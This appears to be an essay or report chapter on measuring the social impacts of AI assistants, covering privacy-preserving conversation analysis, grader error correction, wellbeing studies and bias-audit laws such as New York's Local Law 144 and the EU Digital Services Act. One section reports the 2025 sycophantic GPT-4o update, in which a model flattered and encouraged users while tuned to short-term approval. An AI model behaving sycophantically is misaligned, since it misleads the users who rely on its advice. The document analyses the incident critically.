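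Practitioners at NIST's workshops had no agreed measures for this category. They asked "how to define impact?" and how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others. Open-weight models, which one participant called "harder to monitor and impossible to retract," add to the difficulty because anyone can download and run them, so no single company sees how people use them.

Developers often don't know who their users are. Participants pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. Asking users directly also has problems, since most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

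### Analysing conversations without reading them

Developers do have the conversations themselves, but these contain private information and are far too numerous for people to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses its own models to summarise them:

1. Draw a sample of conversations.
2. Have a model summarise each one, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leave out private details. Software also counts the turns in each conversation, and a model identifies the language.
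3. Convert each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group conversations whose numbers are similar.
4. Discard any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Have a model write a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
6. Have another model check the descriptions and remove any group that still reveals private information.
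7. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad subject such as writing to a narrow one such as dark comedy.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, and more than 92% in every language. It was 84% accurate on a separate set about harmful subjects. These invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can misinterpret slang and sarcasm in its summaries. The results for 15 languages are therefore only limited evidence that Clio handles dialects well.

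Anthropic now samples conversations continuously. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%).

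These findings help evaluators decide what to study. If many people seek emotional support on Saturday nights, a test that contains only office tasks will miss an important use. But the logs don't record what people did next. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio gives no direct view of the full effects on society and is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

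### How minimum group sizes hide small communities

The minimum in step 4 protects people whose conversations might identify them, but it can hide a problem that affects only a few people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum.

A sample of one million conversations might include 500 from one language community. If 2% of those are about residence permits, that makes ten conversations, too few to form a group of their own. Clio might instead put them in a group of 2,000 conversations about immigration. If the assistant gives wrong advice in six of the ten and in 1% of the rest, the error rate for the whole group is about 1.3%. An analyst would have no reason to suspect a rate of 60% in one community.

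An evaluator can avoid this by selecting the community's conversations before sampling. Clio allows such filters, and Anthropic used one to study conversations about the 2024 US elections. The evaluator would then need about 2,500 of the community's conversations to find 50 about permits. This filtering works only if the community's members write in their own language rather than the majority's.

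Even then, the check in step 6 might remove the result. Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. This is reasonable, because a published pattern can expose a community without naming anyone in it. When Anthropic investigates abuse of its services, however, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. If small communities agreed, a developer could give a similar team access to look for harm to them and publish only the team's conclusions.

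Small places are also left out for statistical reasons. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) analysed a million conversations by country and excluded countries with fewer than 200 conversations from its main comparisons because their figures were too uncertain. Another 25 countries and territories, including Tonga and Samoa, did not appear in the sample.

OpenAI (2026) publishes similar statistics about ChatGPT under the name OpenAI Signals. It reports only on groups above a minimum size and adds random noise to the figures, a technique called differential privacy. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would barely affect a count of 10,000, but it could turn a count of 20 into 10 or 30. OpenAI also excludes users who say they are under 18 or who have opted out of having their data used for training.

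Other rules affect some communities more than others. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user the language they use in the most messages, so someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Somali counts as an English speaker. One of its analyses excludes people whose names are not typically masculine or feminine. That could remove many Sikhs, for example, because Sikh parents often give boys and girls the same names.

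### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

To estimate how often an assistant does harm, developers usually have another model grade its replies. When harm is rare, even a very accurate grader can produce a misleading rate. Let *p* be the true rate of harmful replies, *s* the share of them that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The observed rate *q* is

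*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and rearranging gives the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the grader catches 90% of harmful replies, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones and flags 0.2% of all replies, the true rate of harmful replies is (0.002 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.11%. Nearly half of the flagged replies are harmless.

The grader's mistakes can also make the assistant seem to treat groups differently when it doesn't. In the next table, the assistant treats speakers of two dialects equally well, but the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless replies in the minority dialect.

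| Per 100,000 replies | Majority dialect | Minority dialect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful replies | 111 | 111 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Observed rate | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 50% | 33% |

An analyst who applied the majority's error rates to both dialects would estimate the minority's true rate at 0.22%, twice the correct figure. Unlike a consistent grading error in deployment simulation, an error that differs between dialects does not cancel out when an evaluator compares them.

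Measuring *f* directly takes a lot of work. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check about 96,000 harmless replies in each dialect. It is much easier for them to check only the flagged replies, which gives the precision:

true rate = observed rate × precision / *s*

For the minority dialect, this is 0.30% × 0.33 / 0.9, or about 0.11%. People who know the dialect need to check only the 300 flagged replies per 100,000. The evaluator still needs to know *s*. If the grader caught only 45% of harmful replies in the minority dialect, the flags would include about 50 real cases, and an analyst who assumed 90% would report half the true rate. The evaluator can check *s* by giving the grader harmful examples that speakers of the dialect have written.

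Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers made different mistakes on different subjects. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers found these errors by comparing the classifiers' results with a second model's ratings and looking for groups of conversations where the two disagreed. This is an easy way to find possible errors, but it can miss mistakes that both models make, for example on a dialect that neither processes well.

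### Effects on users

Even a perfect grader examines only the assistant's replies. To learn how the assistant affects people, researchers have to follow the people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied the kind of chatbot and conversation, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Heavier daily users tended to be lonelier and more dependent. But participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it.

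Researchers can learn little about small communities from an experiment of this size. With 981 people divided equally between two versions of a chatbot, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. For the same chance of detection in a community that made up 5% of participants, or 49 people, the effect would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by convention. Comparing more than two versions would lower that chance further.

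*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. People who used a chatbot more intensively at the start used it more for companionship later (coefficient 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.32), as did older people. Early use for companionship did not predict more intensive use later (0.03, from −0.06 to 0.12). This order fits the idea that habit leads to attachment, but it does not establish the cause. A bereavement, for example, could lead someone both to see fewer people and to talk more to a chatbot.

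*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial that randomly gave some participants Flourish, a chatbot app designed to improve well-being. Positive emotions improved among those given the app. So did their sense of belonging and their closeness to their university, both of which stayed relatively flat in the control group. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, whether or not they used it, so the results don't reflect only its keenest users. But Flourish has a narrower purpose than a general-purpose assistant and may have different effects, so the trial is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

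The researchers found no significant differences in Flourish's effect between demographic groups after correcting for multiple comparisons, but this does not show that everyone benefited equally. A trial just large enough to detect the app's average effect would need about 21 times as many people to detect an equally large difference in effect between a group that makes up 5% of participants and everyone else.

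Anthropic's June report measures learning only by users' own opinions. The company linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions and found that 68% said they learned more with AI. People who handed over whole tasks said so about as often as others. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments do not rule out a loss of skill. A better test would measure how well people do similar work a month later without the assistant, and compare them with a randomly chosen group that never had it.

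The sample has gaps too. Only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so someone who gave up on Claude after receiving bad advice would probably not appear.

### The update that users liked

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through four kinds of checks before release, according to OpenAI.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the update |
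|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious use, plus answers about subjects such as suicide | Included no measure of sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

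OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not explicitly ask its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had learned from early use and feedback of the problem that its earlier checks had missed, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's general user base. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage until it could restore the previous version. In its account, OpenAI does not estimate how many people acted on the model's advice or say whether some groups suffered more than others.

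The users' ratings were a proxy for how well the replies served them. A person who wants to confront their family may give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages them and regret it a week later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger trial with the same ratings would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

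OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Its later deployment simulations track whether a model encourages emotional reliance, so it now regularly measures at least one related behaviour.

These changes mostly concern how the model behaves. To measure the model's effect on users, OpenAI could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for a few weeks and ask both groups about their well-being and relationships. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a month's follow-up for each seems feasible, though it would slow releases.

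### What developers and outsiders measure

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on social impact. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) in seven areas: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

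Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers found outside studies by searching for these subjects, but included developers' reports whether or not they mentioned the subjects. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the evaluation was.

The decline in developers' reporting is more informative, because it compares developers' reports with their own earlier ones. In the third quarter of 2022, their reports averaged 2.25 for environmental costs, though this covered only four models. In the third quarter of 2025, the average for 11 models was 0.18. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Developers evidently knew how to report these things but stopped doing so. One developer told the researchers that companies avoid publishing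 environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps, especially on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can test by questioning a model. They concentrate on well-known American and Chinese models, so people who use less popular ones have less evidence about them. Outsiders cannot measure the electricity a company used or the wages it paid to moderators unless the company provides the data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and there were almost no outside evaluations of those conditions.

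Reuel and colleagues surveyed only what evaluators can assess without studying a particular use. They left out effects on people and society, such as those on trust, inequality and employment, so a model could score perfectly in all seven areas and still make its users lonelier. In ten interviews with developers, they also asked what leads a company to evaluate social impact. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, if they affect business results "or if regulation forces us."

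## Do audits and assessments change anything?

Some governments now require organisations to evaluate their AI systems, but the findings protect people only if someone acts on them. Someone has to publish the findings or send them to a body with power over the system. A particular organisation has to be responsible for the fault and have a duty, or at least a strong reason, to fix it. Someone then has to check whether the fix worked.

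After the study of racial disparities in US tax audits, the Internal Revenue Service could not show that the disparity had narrowed, even with a follow-up check. Even less is known about the effects of Eticas's audit of a Latin American child-welfare system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020 and that the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Eticas cannot say whether anyone adopted its recommendations.

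### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit of them every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, set out what the auditor must calculate. If the tool chooses who advances, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

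The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 from each group score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1 for women. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The auditor may also combine data from different jobs and from different employers that use the same tool. Suppose 50 employers share a tool, and each has 200 Black and 200 white applicants. At 49 of them, the tool selects half of each group. At the other, it selects half of the white applicants but only a quarter of the Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.5 at that employer but 0.99 in the pooled data, and all 50 employers could post the same audit. The overall figures for pymetrics hid real disparities in the same way.

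Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity found in an audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for evidence that 391 employers were following the law. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

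Employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. A job-seeker cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score. An employer without a published audit might also use no such tool, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where nobody can find it. The study calls this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not.

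An employer that expects a bad result has a reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might supply the evidence for it. Published audits therefore probably show better results than audits of all employers would.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits because the city keeps no central collection. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, some of them for small groups, so a single low ratio could be due to chance. A repeat audit would help show whether it was, but the researchers found only 13 successors from 2024 to the 25 reports from 2023. Some organisations had also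 replaced the old report with the new one, which erases the record of any change.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unrecorded. If all the unrecorded applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie in this range:

*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

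For example, a tool might select 30 of 50 known Black applicants, or 60%, the same rate as for the most favoured group. If another 20 applicants whose race was not recorded were all Black, the true rate could be from 43%, if none of them were selected, to 71%, if all were. The impact ratio could then be from 0.71 to 1.19. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unrecorded applicants had the same mix of groups as the recorded ones, the figure fell to 28%.

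### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, which included better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

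Enforcement may now become stricter. In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also got more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A larger staff could catch more audits that break the rules, but even a compliant audit can hide a disparity at a single job.

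The comptroller's office has also shown the value of follow-up audits, which let the public learn whether recommendations were carried out without relying on the city's word. In 2023 it made recommendations about the city government's own use of AI. When it checked again in 2026, it found that the city had only partly carried them out, according to McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*.

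### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create, such as risks to children and fundamental rights. Every year, they must repeat the assessment and pay for an independent audit. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* points out, these audits test compliance with the Act. A platform can satisfy the auditor that it assessed a risk and took reasonable measures even if nobody knows how many people the platform has harmed.

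The Act goes further than New York's law by requiring platforms to respond to their audits. A platform has one month to set out how it will follow its auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them and describe what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in November 2024, and some of the auditors' opinions were negative.

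The European Commission has acted against a company for failing to submit a risk assessment. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain without first submitting an assessment of its risks, which included addiction among children. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission could easily show that the assessment was missing, but proving that the app had harmed teenagers could have taken years.

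The Commission can also challenge a completed assessment. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products. Temu's assessment had relied on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. Evidence from test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys. With only Temu's assessment, a regulator would have had much less evidence of the problem.

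The effect of the audits is harder to isolate. In December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports, the Commission opened the investigation that led to its fine against X, so the reports cannot have prompted that investigation.

### When audits led to change

The best-known case of companies improving after an audit involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three commercial products, all of which made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

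| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The second audit added two companies that the first had not named, Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that publicity pushed the companies named in the first audit to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos before, so they may have improved as well. Both audits used the same photographs, so the companies named in the first could have adjusted their software to do well on them. The results also concern a narrow task, and a lower error rate does not show that anyone suffered less harm.

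A later audit led to a fix that was tested with the manufacturer. The 2019 *Science* study found that a health algorithm predicted costs instead of illness. The researchers reported this to the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem on the records of about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to combine predicted costs with predicted health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This test used existing records, so it shows that a better target was available but not whether more Black patients received care.

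The manufacturer cooperated by choice, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, had less choice after the US Justice Department accused its advertising system of discriminating in who saw housing adverts. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to reduce differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who saw it. By the end of 2023, it had to keep the difference within 10% on sex for 91.7% of the adverts covered, and on estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0%. An independent reviewer checked the results, and a court could enforce the agreement. The targets cover only who sees an advert, so meeting them would not show who found a home. But the settlement specified who was responsible, what they had to achieve and who would check, which Local Law 144 mostly does not do once an audit finds a disparity.

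### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Under both Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act, the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though employers may choose not to publish failures.

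Good evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected industrial plants that would no longer pick their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. A bias audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but a regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

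An audit's scope can matter as much as who conducts it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York's rules do not specify whether an audit must cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The rules also allow invented data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

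Contracts can prevent an evaluation from starting. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with its own experts on AI governance, whose licence for a new AI product would have barred any "test or review". The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies must ensure that their contracts let them test AI systems, but a private buyer has to negotiate that right for itself.

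The client may also decide whether anyone else sees the results. Eticas describes three full audits from its work in Latin America, but only the audit of the hospital tool Robot Laura is public. The child-welfare and job-matching audits remain unreleased. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments across the Global South in a decade, which they attribute mainly to a lack of funded demand. Eticas also carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The developers willingly shared code and data, but a team that fixed every problem gained no certificate and no advantage in bidding for public contracts.

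Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. They have a commercial interest in this advice. Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to help employers comply with Local Law 144. The count may also miss audits that Eticas does not know about. Still, funders seem well placed to act, because a funder prompted the child-welfare audit and secured the data for it. They would also need to require publication, since the report from that audit went unpublished and achieved little.

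### The US dispute over disparate impact

An audit's effect also depends on whether the disparity it finds has legal consequences. In the United States, employers can face disparate-impact liability for an unjustified disparity even if nobody intended it.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. He argued in the order, as the Office of Legal Counsel later did, that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race, and he said they should choose people on merit instead. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

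Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September 2026. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* states that "neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress". It stresses that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, and adds that looking at effects can expose disguised deliberate discrimination.

The practical disagreement is about whether employers facing the threat of liability will replace a bad test with a better one or quietly hire by quota. An employer that uses software can more easily find a better test, because it can compare several models on past applications and choose an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity before it assesses anyone. The federal objection still applies, since choosing a model partly for its racial effects takes race into account. But the employer can then apply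 the same model to everyone.

With less federal enforcement, applicants depend more on private lawsuits and state law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A lawsuit in San Francisco may help settle who is responsible. Derek Mobley, who says he was turned down for more than 100 positions, is suing Workday, whose software screened the applications. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. The clients can still be liable, so neither side can safely rely on the other to test the software.

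Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and most users of those systems to complete yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, gives people notice, an explanation of unfavourable decisions and ways to seek correction or human review, but it drops the yearly impact assessments. A rejected applicant will be able to question the decision, but may never learn that the tool rejects people from their community more often.

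### Do audits make bad systems look respectable?

Some critics think a weak audit can be worse than none. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit of that target then makes the choice seem authoritative. For example, an audit might confirm that a welfare department investigates every group at the same rate, without anyone asking whether the department should score claimants at all.

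Local Law 144 has produced some of this false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but they could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit. Dunham describes employers who ask a vendor whether its tool has passed an audit, receive a report and check nothing else.

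Even so, Ragnedda and Ruiu call audits necessary, and want them to cover whether the people affected can contest a system's decisions. The case for imperfect audits is that others can build on them. The face-analysis audit tested only one task, on photographs of 1,270 people, but companies still improved their products. Local Law 144's audits are poor, but publishing them let researchers show how poor they are and propose better rules.

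That defence works only if an audit publishes enough for others to find its mistakes, including how many people were in each group and how many were left out. A bare "pass" reassures people without giving them evidence to check. A bad result must also be able to affect whether the system is used. Amsterdam had said what it wanted from its welfare tool and abandoned the tool when the pilot fell short, whereas no result under Local Law 144 would by itself require an employer to stop using a tool.
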